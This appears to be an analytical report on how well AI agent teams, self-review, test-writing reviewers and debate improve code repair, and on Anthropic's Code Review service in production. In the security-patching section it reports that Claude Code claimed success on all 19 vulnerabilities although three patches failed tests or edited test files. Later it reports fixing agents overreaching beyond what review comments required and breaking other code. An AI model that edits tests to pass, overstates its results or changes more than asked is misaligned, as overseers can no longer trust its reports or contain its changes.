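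A false alarm does less harm if the reviewer only reports it and the writer decides what to do. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same project and, in one trial, randomly told them that correct work had failed verification. The agents, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, could run code, and their work still passed after about 98% of these needless repair rounds. False alarms still added up over a chain. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of feedback.

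### Review on real issues

Evidence from real repositories is less encouraging than the contest results. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 review its own patches for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For the review, it was given written guidance on checking assumptions and tracing how the code runs, but was told not to run tests.

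The review fixed eight issues and broke two, raising the number resolved from 407 to 413. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the gain may be chance. The review fixed only 9% of the 93 failing patches, whereas Codex had fixed 64% of its own wrong answers to the contest problems. Some of the 93 may be impossible to fix because the benchmark's tests reject correct patches, but a reviewer that only reads the code also has much more to get wrong in a full project than in a contest problem.

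One of the two regressions was in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The review added a check that read a variable before it was assigned a value. The issue's own test fails on the new patch, so running it would have exposed the mistake.

The score may also miss some improvements. The review changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after it, and Zhai and colleagues judged that 60 of those changes addressed a possible defect. They confirmed three by adding a test that the original patch failed and the revised one passed. They based most of the other judgments on reading the code.

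Zhai and colleagues did not run an ordinary review on the same 500 issues, so they cannot tell whether the special guidance mattered there. They did run one in a smaller study with Claude Opus 4.8, where 44 selected issues had complete results. The original patches resolved 33 of these issues, the patches after guided review also resolved 33, and the patches after ordinary review resolved 32. In this smaller study, a review that involved only reading did not improve the results.

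### A reviewer that writes a test

A reviewer can return a test that the patch fails instead of a rewritten patch. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop of drafting, testing and revising around this idea. A test agent reads the issue and the unpatched project, without seeing the draft, and writes a test of the requested behaviour. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the unpatched code. A repair agent writes a patch, receives the test's output and revises up to five times, but it cannot edit the test. The loop ends when the patch passes, though the agent can also submit a failing patch if it believes the test is wrong.

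In one Django issue, the code was supposed to raise an error if the `real_apps` argument had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was not empty, so the code accepted an empty list. The test agent had written a test for this case, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

Tao and colleagues varied who wrote the tests. The last column is a reference in which the feedback came from the benchmark's own hidden tests:

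| Repair agent and benchmark | No test | Tests by Qwen3.5-35B | Tests by GPT-5.6 | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6, Verified | 81.5% | not tested | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | not tested | 62.3% | 73.4% |

The loop raised the resolve rate when GPT-5.6 wrote the tests and lowered it when Qwen did. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests failed on the unpatched code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. A repair agent that relies on an incorrect test will change a correct patch until it passes that test.

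The gain on SWE-bench Pro was under one point, although the hidden tests raised the rate by almost 12 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single test of one behaviour is too narrow for this benchmark, where the typical issue has three failing tests that a fix must make pass, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified.

Tao and colleagues improved both roles by training one copy of Qwen to write tests and another to repair code. After training, 62.2% of the tests were valid, and the pair resolved 72.6% of the Verified issues. The trained repair agent resolved 68.3% without any test, so the review loop added 4.3 points. The loop also used more computation, because an agent had to write the test and some patches went through extra revisions.

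Cuadron and Gupta's experiments also suggest that a specific failure is more useful than a general objection. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told only that verification had failed, they repaired about 30% of mistakes after one round and between 54% and 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. Across all ten models in the study, one bare message after each failure raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

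## Do several agents beat one agent given the same budget?

The loop that Tao and colleagues built around GPT-5.6 raised the model's resolve rate by about four points, but it also made more model calls than the agent working alone. Most published gains for multi-agent systems are similarly hard to interpret, because a single agent might also improve if it used the extra tokens for a longer run or several attempts. A comparison is weak evidence for collaboration unless both sides get the same resources.

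### What a fair comparison holds equal

In a fair comparison, the team and the single agent use the same model and the same tools. If only the team can run tests, it will probably win, but the tests may be the reason rather than the number of agents.

A fair comparison gives the single agent and the group the same total number of tokens, including the tokens they read. In a revision round, each of n agents reads all n analyses, so if each analysis is L tokens long, the group reads n²L tokens. With analyses of 2,000 tokens, three agents read 18,000 tokens and ten agents read 200,000. A study that counts only written tokens leaves these out.

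On code, a single agent can use its budget well by writing several patches and selecting one. With eight attempts and a judge to choose among them, GPT-5.4 nano rose from 67.0% to 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified without any debate. If a study leaves out this baseline, a panel's gain may come simply from having more than one attempt.

Finally, researchers need to run each system several times, because the same agent solves different issues on different runs. Only the issues that one system solves and the other does not can separate the two. If these make up a share q of N issues, the standard error of the difference in resolve rates is about

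√(q / N)

With 500 issues and q at 20%, the standard error is 2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2.6 points would require about 2,300 attempts per system, or between four and five runs through the benchmark.

### Two published gains

SWE-Debate leads by 13 issues, or 2.6 points, but Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, token counts or costs for this result, and they did not test a single agent that writes several patches and selects one. A lead of 13 passes the usual 5% significance test only if there were fewer than about 40 issues that one system solved and the other did not. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, there would have been about 240 such issues. Systems that search the code so differently probably differed on well over 40, so the lead is weak evidence for debate.

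Under the published settings, the system makes 11 model calls to write, refine and merge the plans. It also makes calls to build and rank the chains, and runs a tree search of up to 20 iterations. A single coding agent can also make dozens of calls on one issue, so it is unclear which system used more tokens.

*AgentForge* (2026) reports a much larger gain on SWE-bench Lite. A team that included a planner, a tester and a debugger resolved 40.0% of the issues, 26 points more than the 14% resolved by a single-agent baseline. That baseline is weak. In 2024, the best of the four open-source agents in the DEIBase experiments resolved 27.3% of the same 300 issues alone, and Agentless resolved 32%, though their models may differ from AgentForge's. In an ablation on 100 issues, the tester and the debugger together contributed the most. A single agent with a command line can also test its code and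 fix what fails, so the gain may come from checking the code rather than from dividing the work.

### Why one agent might use the same tokens better

An agent that summarises its findings for another agent may leave out something important. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team writes from C. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

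I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing information cannot add to what it reveals about the answer. The consequence for accuracy follows because anyone who has C could write the same messages and then decide exactly as their reader would. The best possible decision from C is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible decision from M.

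In the Django password example, suppose an analyst reads the function that launches the session but leaves the text conversion out of its notes. An agent that writes the synthesis from those notes alone cannot recover the missing fact, but one that had read the code still could.

The inequality is a limited guide to code repair. It compares a team with one agent that has everything the team has, but analysts who search different files may together read more than any one of them. It also describes an ideal reader with unlimited time to think. The issue and the project's code often contain enough information to work out the right fix, and in those cases agents fail because they do not reason well enough. The inequality cannot show whether several agents reason better than one, so that has to be tested by experiment.

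Tran and Kiela used multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, such as the founding year of the city where a film's director was born. They capped the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and split the cap among the agents in a team. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over all eight combinations of model and question set. In the sequential team, the agents work through the steps of a plan in order. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

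| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, a budget too small for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. Debate and the ensemble almost caught up at 10,000 tokens, when each agent had enough tokens to finish its reasoning. The ensemble scored poorly at small budgets, and sampling carries the same risk, because several attempts help only if each one gets enough tokens to succeed.

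The teams often used more of the token cap than the single agent did. With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 per question alone and 480 to 570 in the sequential team. On the harder set of 1,175 questions, it answered 33.1% correctly alone and 28.7% in the team. Both were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124 and only the team on 72, so a perfect selector between them would have scored 39.2%. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent solved, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

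### When a team should win

The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context, and models often use long or messy contexts badly. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up when the context becomes hard to use. They tested this with Qwen3-30B by damaging the text it received:

- When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, the single agent led. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better.
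- When they covered tokens with a blank symbol, the team also took the lead at 70%.
- When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at 70%.
- When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

A coding agent's context usually fills up with files that turn out not to matter and output from earlier commands, which are more like the irrelevant sentences in these tests than the random words. If they have a similar effect, a team would gain little from its fresh contexts. But none of the tests used code or tools, and a long repair run may involve far more clutter than a few added sentences.

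### More debate or more samples

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with majority voting across 23 small models, using nine answers for each method. Three agents debated for three rounds, while the vote used nine independent answers from one model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school maths, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on commonsense questions. The vote matched or beat debate, and on the commonsense questions it was 2.3 points better.

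Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat up to five. Debate did correct some mistakes, with mixed teams overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But voting over the same number of answers was at least as accurate, without agents having to reread a growing transcript.

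*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work with the same result, including a 2025 finding that majority voting accounts for most of the improvement credited to debate. Votes are harder to count for patches than for short answers, so on code a weak selector would reduce the single agent's advantage.

A single longer answer uses even fewer tokens, but it is sometimes less accurate than debate. *The Cost of Consensus* tested one agent with ten times the usual output limit and instructions to work carefully, try several approaches and check its answer. On hard multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while ten debating copies scored 60.7% with 17,401. The paper concludes that the longer answer does as well as debate or better for every model, but in its own figures Qwen scored 43.5% on the maths problems with the longer answer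 and 58.8% with debate. Isolated self-correction did slightly better than debate on those problems, with less than a third of the tokens.

### Coordination on tasks that need tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. In the independent team, agents worked separately and a last step joined their outputs. In the centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised team, agents debated as equals. The hybrid team had an orchestrator, and its agents also exchanged messages directly.

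The resolve rates in the table are averages on SWE-bench Verified. The other two columns are averages for each arrangement that the researchers applied to all six benchmarks. A turn is one exchange between an agent and its model.

| Arrangement | Resolve rate | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Hybrid | 51.1% | 44.3 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 50.6% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
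| Decentralised | 49.4% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Independent | 44.4% | 11.4 | 17.2 |

Every team scored below the single agent, but each of the eight models available for this benchmark attempted only 20 issues, so each arrangement's success rate is based on 160 attempts. The hybrid team had about two fewer successful attempts than the single agent, and the independent team had about 12 fewer. For any one model and arrangement, the confidence interval was typically 20 points either way.

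The independent team's error amplification of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It is not a ratio of failure rates, and on SWE-bench Verified the independent team failed only 1.16 times as often as the single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams. The ranking still makes sense, since an orchestrator that checks results can stop a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

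The independent team also cannot serve as the sampling baseline that a fair test needs, because its last step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The team therefore could not benefit from one agent being right. A selector in that step might have changed the result.

Kim, Gu and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per task. Yet they report that success per 1,000 tokens fell from 67.7 for the single agent to 13.6 for the hybrid team, while average success rates across the benchmarks were almost equal, at 46.6% and 45.2%. By those figures, the hybrid team used nearly five times as many tokens. They may not have counted the messages between agents when matching tokens. If so, the teams had more resources and still did no better on code.

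Teams did much better than the single agent on financial analysis. The centralised team raised accuracy from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Crafting an object there takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a team used up its budget dividing those steps among its agents. Code repair resembles both tasks. Several agents can search different parts of a project at once, but each edit depends on the ones before it and on the test results.

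### One agent or several on security bugs

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared repair systems on 19 security vulnerabilities in Java projects, taken from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each system received the code, an input that crashed the program and the change that had introduced the fault. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The multi-agent system divided the work among agents that retrieved code, diagnosed the cause, planned the fix, wrote it, tested it and reflected on failures, rather than giving several agents the same task. Another system, a fixed workflow, followed the same steps every time without planning.

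| System | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Team | 13 | 8 |
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 |

With GPT-5, the team fixed three vulnerabilities that the single agent missed, and the single agent fixed two that the team missed. With Sonnet, the team fixed two that the single agent missed, and the single agent fixed seven that the team missed. Even the seven-to-two split would occur about 18% of the time by chance, so neither comparison shows a reliable difference in success.

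The difference in token use is much clearer. On the ten vulnerabilities that both fixed with GPT-5, the single agent used about 17,500 tokens on average and the team about 132,000. Xu and colleagues did not test giving the single agent the team's budget, which would have allowed seven attempts. Most of the team's tokens went to hard cases. The team needed five agent calls for a typical easy vulnerability but 42 to 60 for three difficult ones, because each failed patch sent the work back through reflection, retrieval and planning.

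Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, had the best result. It differs from the single agent in the table mainly in its tools. It can write and run its own scripts, while the other agent could only use a fixed set of search, editing and testing commands. It also used far more tokens, between about 100,000 and 370,000 on the vulnerabilities with reported figures. The result is therefore evidence for better tools and a larger budget, and little evidence about the number of agents.

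Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but three of its patches failed the functional tests or involved edits to the test files. One of the three was for an infinite loop in ZooKeeper (a system for coordinating servers), where Claude Code stopped before testing its patch on every crashing input. The GPT-5 team, which had an agent whose only job was testing, fixed that vulnerability. A single agent required to pass the same tests before finishing might have fixed it too.

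### Debate on other coding tasks

In *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025; published in a software-engineering journal in 2026) tested debate on four coding tasks other than repair: predicting a program's input from its output, predicting the output from the input, translating code between Python and Java, and summarising code. Three agents answered in turn, each reading the previous answers, and a judge picked one answer. The agents and judge repeated this for three subtasks per problem, such as translating the code, fixing its syntax and then fixing its logic.

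The researchers also tried an improved version in which, if the judge found no acceptable answer, it explained why and the agents debated again. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on some of the tests. The vote used five separate answers, and the specialised method is an earlier single-model technique for that task, without debate.

| Task and test set | One answer | Vote | Specialised method | Plain debate | Debate with retries |
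|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict input, CRUXEval | 34.5 | 34.7 | 69.3 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Predict output, CRUXEval | 15.8 | 15.1 | 73.6 | 27.8 | 93.2 |
| Predict output, LiveCodeBench | 9.9 | 9.5 | 65.3 | 50.1 | 48.4 |
| Translate, EvalPlus (Python) | 69.5 | 65.2 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 47.0 |
| Translate, EvalPlus (Java) | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 68.9 | 80.5 |

Debate with retries produced some of the best scores, but several baselines look broken. On output prediction, GPT-4o scored 15.8% with a single answer, while DeepSeek-Coder, a much smaller model, scored 29.2% on the same problems. GPT-4o also scored zero on every Java test set, with and without the vote. A mismatch between its answer format and the scoring program is a more likely explanation than an inability to write Java. On the Python part of EvalPlus, a single answer beat every version of debate by more than 20 points, yet Chun and colleagues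 do not count the single answer as the best method on any test.

The specialised methods are the more credible baselines, and they used far fewer tokens. On input prediction, debate with retries beat the specialised method by 4.2 points, a difference the researchers describe as not statistically significant. It used 26.9 million tokens for the 800 problems, compared with 1.0 million for the specialised method. Nobody tested the specialised method with 26 answers per problem and a vote.

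Chun and colleagues examined the 786 debates in which the judge accepted no answer. In 59%, the agents began in agreement and drifted apart, often because each round led them to find different faults in an answer they had shared. In 28%, they disagreed throughout. The other 13% went from disagreement to agreement on a bad answer, and in about half of those, the agents had shared a false assumption from the beginning. Conformity looks rare in these figures partly because they exclude debates in which the judge accepted a wrong answer. The drift is a reason to stop early, and a version that ended the debate at the first acceptable answer used fewer tokens than plain debate on every task.

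### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

A single agent that solves more issues leaves fewer for a team to add. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents changes in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified and a benchmark of command-line tasks, this rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

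The threshold is much less certain than that suggests. The first number, 0.040, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even if the second number were exact. The second number also loses statistical significance when the researchers account for having only six benchmarks. They still call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant shows only that models that score well alone also score well in teams.

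Tran and Kiela looked for the same trend across several versions of Gemini. Newer models did better both as single agents and in sequential teams, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Better models did not make teams useful on those questions, but the results can't show a team lead shrinking because the teams had no lead to begin with.

The case on the other side is that a high score reduces the room for improvement without making help less useful on the issues that remain. To compare gains at different starting points, it helps to calculate the share of failures that the extra work removed. All but the last row of this table use SWE-bench Verified:

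| Single agent | Extra work | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Debate over plans | 38.8% | 41.4% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Eight patches and a judge | 67.0% | 76.4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Its own review, without running tests | 81.4% | 82.6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 | Tests from a second agent | 81.5% | 85.7% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | Tests from a second agent | 61.6% | 62.3% | 2% |

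The largest gains came from separate attempts and from tests, while debate and review without tests removed few failures from either an older or a newer model. The gains do not follow the strength of the model. In the last two rows, the same model got the same kind of help but improved by very different amounts, and it improved less on the benchmark where it had more room to improve.

These rows come from different studies with different budgets, so they cannot show how much collaboration itself contributes. None of the studies compared a panel against a single strong 2026 agent on repository issues using equal total tokens, repeated runs, and a baseline that selects among several patches.

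## How is the pattern used in production code review?

Anthropic sells a service called Code Review, in which several agents study the same code separately, as the analysts on a repair panel do. The agents review a pull request and list suspected bugs instead of writing a patch. Anthropic announced the service in March 2026 and had made it generally available by November. The company also uses it on its own code and has published some of the results.

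### How Code Review works

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a service that starts a team of agents when a developer opens a pull request. The agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks every suspected bug against what the code does. The system deletes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It labels each one "Important" if the author should fix it before merging, "Nit" if it is minor, and "Pre-existing" if the bug was in the project before the change.

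*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a verification step at Anthropic in which other agents vote on each finding. The vote can remove false findings, but it cannot recover a bug that all the first agents missed. Suppose the first agents report ten real bugs and ten false ones, and a finding needs two votes out of three to be kept. Each verifier accepts a real bug 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. If the verifiers err independently, about nine real bugs and two false ones remain, so the share of findings that are real rises from 50% to 81%. If all three always vote alike, eight real bugs and three false ones remain, and the share is 73%.

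Code Review keeps the separate analyses and the final judge from the research pattern. Synthesis only removes duplicates and writes a summary, because a review can list any number of bugs while a repair panel has to end with one patch. Anthropic describes no revision round in which the agents read one another's findings and rewrite their own. Without one, no agent can persuade another to drop a real bug, though the verifiers can still vote to reject it. The agents also can't combine two partly understood clues into one finding.

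Giving each agent its own class of problem also removes much of the overlap that a panel relies on. In Code Review, perhaps only one agent looks for a given kind of fault, so the others may not catch what it misses.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, structured its reviewer differently. A coordinating model decides when to launch the sub-reviewers and calls a tool to do so, much like the centralised teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested. Early on, the program crashed on a small share of very large changes because the command's arguments were too long. Cloudflare's code now passes the prompt through the program's input stream.

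### The March figures

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it used Code Review, and 54% did afterwards. The system found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average.

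One of the small changes, a single line in a live service, looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. Code Review flagged it as critical, and the engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

The rise from 16% to 54% measures how much reviewers comment, not how many bugs they prevent. Anthropic's engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and many pull requests got only a quick look from a colleague. One would expect a low starting figure from tired reviewers, and any system told to look for bugs would probably raise it. The increase would mean more if Anthropic had counted how many of the new comments led to a fix.

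The error rate depends on how many findings engineers rated. In the version sold to customers, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can ignore both. If engineers rated only 5% of the findings, a figure of 1% marked incorrect would mean that one in five rated findings was wrong. If they checked every finding carefully, it would mean that the verifiers had removed nearly all the false alarms, a far better result than reviewers achieved in most controlled tests.

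### The October figures

By October, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Wang reports that from June to September, the number of merged pull requests to that codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted (undid after merging) fell by more than 40%. The team aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents.

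The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5% of them, then merges 2,000 and reverts 3%. The share has fallen by 40%, but the number of reverts has risen from 50 to 60. Since Wang gives both figures only as "more than", the number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

The larger difficulty is working out what caused the drop. Code Review was already running on nearly every pull request at Anthropic in March, so the comparison between June and September is between two periods that both had it. At most, the figures could reflect improvements to the reviewer. They could also reflect any of the other checks that a change passes through:

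- Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced it.
- During review, the automated tests must pass, and a separate security review can block the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none.
- After approval, the tests run again on the latest version of the project. Anthropic's employees use new features before the public does.

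Some of these measures can lower the revert rate without preventing bugs. The team releases changes behind feature flags, which let it turn off a failing feature without reverting the code. Agents may also split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the number of merges and make each one less risky. The models that write the code may have improved over the summer. Unless the team counted reverts over a fixed period after each merge, a change from late September had less time to go wrong than one from June.

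Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, repeats the figures and notes that automated review is one part of that team's broader process.

A control group would separate these causes. Anthropic could run Code Review on every change, withhold the comments on a random half, and compare revert rates. If 4% of changes were reverted when comments were withheld and 2.4% when they were shown, about 1,900 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September, so sample size would not be an obstacle. A company that did not want to withhold warnings about real bugs could instead randomly assign each change a quick or a deep review. Customers can already choose between those levels for each repository.

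### Reviews that did not end

One pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). At the average price customers pay, fifty reviews would cost between $750 and $1,250.

A loop like this can start whenever one agent reviews and another fixes, because every fix is new code in which the next review may find something wrong. If each round of fixes leads to one new finding on average, the loop has no natural end. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes the same problem with a pull request that handled refunds. Each round found more refund bugs. Many were real, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

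Capping review at three rounds saves money and time, but reaching the cap doesn't show that the code is correct. A change that still has serious faults after three rounds of repairs may have a flawed design, so asking the author to rethink it is sensible. The three-round limit is also roughly in line with Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, where agents gained little after the fourth failure message.

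InfoQ also reports that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. An old project can keep producing such findings however the author revises the new lines. Some are valuable. While reviewing a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Code Review found an older bug nearby that silently wiped the store of encryption keys on every sync. The "Pre-existing" label lets a team keep such findings without holding up the change. Teams can also add their own rules to a file of review instructions. Anthropic suggests one that drops minor comments after the first review, so that a small fix doesn't go through seven rounds over style alone.

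### When an agent acts on the comments

In March, Code Review only commented, and people decided what to fix and what to merge. Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, a set of agents launched in beta in November, partly automates both decisions. One agent, PR Steward, edits the code in response to comments and failing tests. Another, Claude Approvals, can approve routine changes under a policy that the team writes. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in a mode where it posts its decisions but approves nothing.

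False alarms do more harm once an agent acts on them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that when a developer runs the `/ship` command, Claude fixes only the findings it judges to be valid, and treats comments from other companies' bots as claims to test against the code. Osmani, who co-wrote the October account with Wang, adds that at higher effort settings the review reports more findings, including some it is less sure about. Checking findings before fixing them therefore matters more at those settings.

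Correct review comments can also lead to harmful changes. Imbue (2026), an AI company, gave Code Review's comments to a fixing agent and found that the agent sometimes changed more than the comment required and broke something else. Imbue calls this overreach and says it was common among the regressions it saw. It compared full comments of more than 6,000 characters with summaries of under 1,000 and found that the extra detail made overreach easier. After each push, the PR Steward agent posts what it changed and how to reverse it, which makes mistakes easier to undo.

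Teams can also base approval on Code Review's findings, but a clean report from a lenient reviewer is weak evidence that the code is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the lenient reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's tests, though it worked alone there.

### Every voter is Claude

In October, paddo objected that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer in Anthropic's process are all Claude, so they are likely to share blind spots. Correlated errors make this a reasonable worry, and paddo's own tests suggest it applies to code. The tests replay real changes from a working project and grade each model's version with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at four different effort settings, while Sonnet included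 it in all 80 of its runs. On another change, no model from any company passed.

These few cases come from one developer, but they are some evidence that a coding agent can repeat a mistake even when it starts over.

The developer also went through logs of reviews from 20 September to 27 October. After Claude had reviewed a change, a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviewed it as well, and Claude then checked the second model's findings against the code. The logs contained 597 reports from second models, of which 51 could be matched to a change that Claude had already reviewed:

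| Result of the second model's review | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Found at least one bug that Claude confirmed | 45 of 51 |
| Found at least one serious bug | 29 of 51 |

The serious bugs included one that counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, which Codex and Grok found separately, and one that let a user read another user's files. About one in four of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them.

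The numbers are rough, by paddo's own account. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and a higher setting might have caught more. Some code was added between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new rather than missed by Claude. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of them. The large pull request with the refund bugs accounts for 12 of the 29 serious results. Without it, 17 serious results remain among at most 39 reviews, which is still 44% or more. But the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes in one developer's projects, which is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere.

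The log also has no second review by Claude for comparison. A fresh Claude session might have found some of the same bugs, as repeated reviews did in controlled tests of cross-model review, so it is unclear from the log how much of the gain came from using a different company's model. Claude also checked the findings, so the count could be too low or too high. It may have rejected real bugs for the same reason it had missed them, or accepted false ones that sounded convincing.

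Anthropic already has a way to test the objection. Its team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. The team could add a second company's model to the vote and see whether the score rises more than it does with one more Claude. Past incidents are bugs that got through, so they measure what a reviewer misses, and the team would need a set of correct changes to measure false alarms. After many adjustments against the same incidents, the score may also overstate how good the reviewer is. Still, this would be a fairer comparison than the log kept by paddo, who has never scored the second models and admits to not knowing whether Grok adds anything to Codex.
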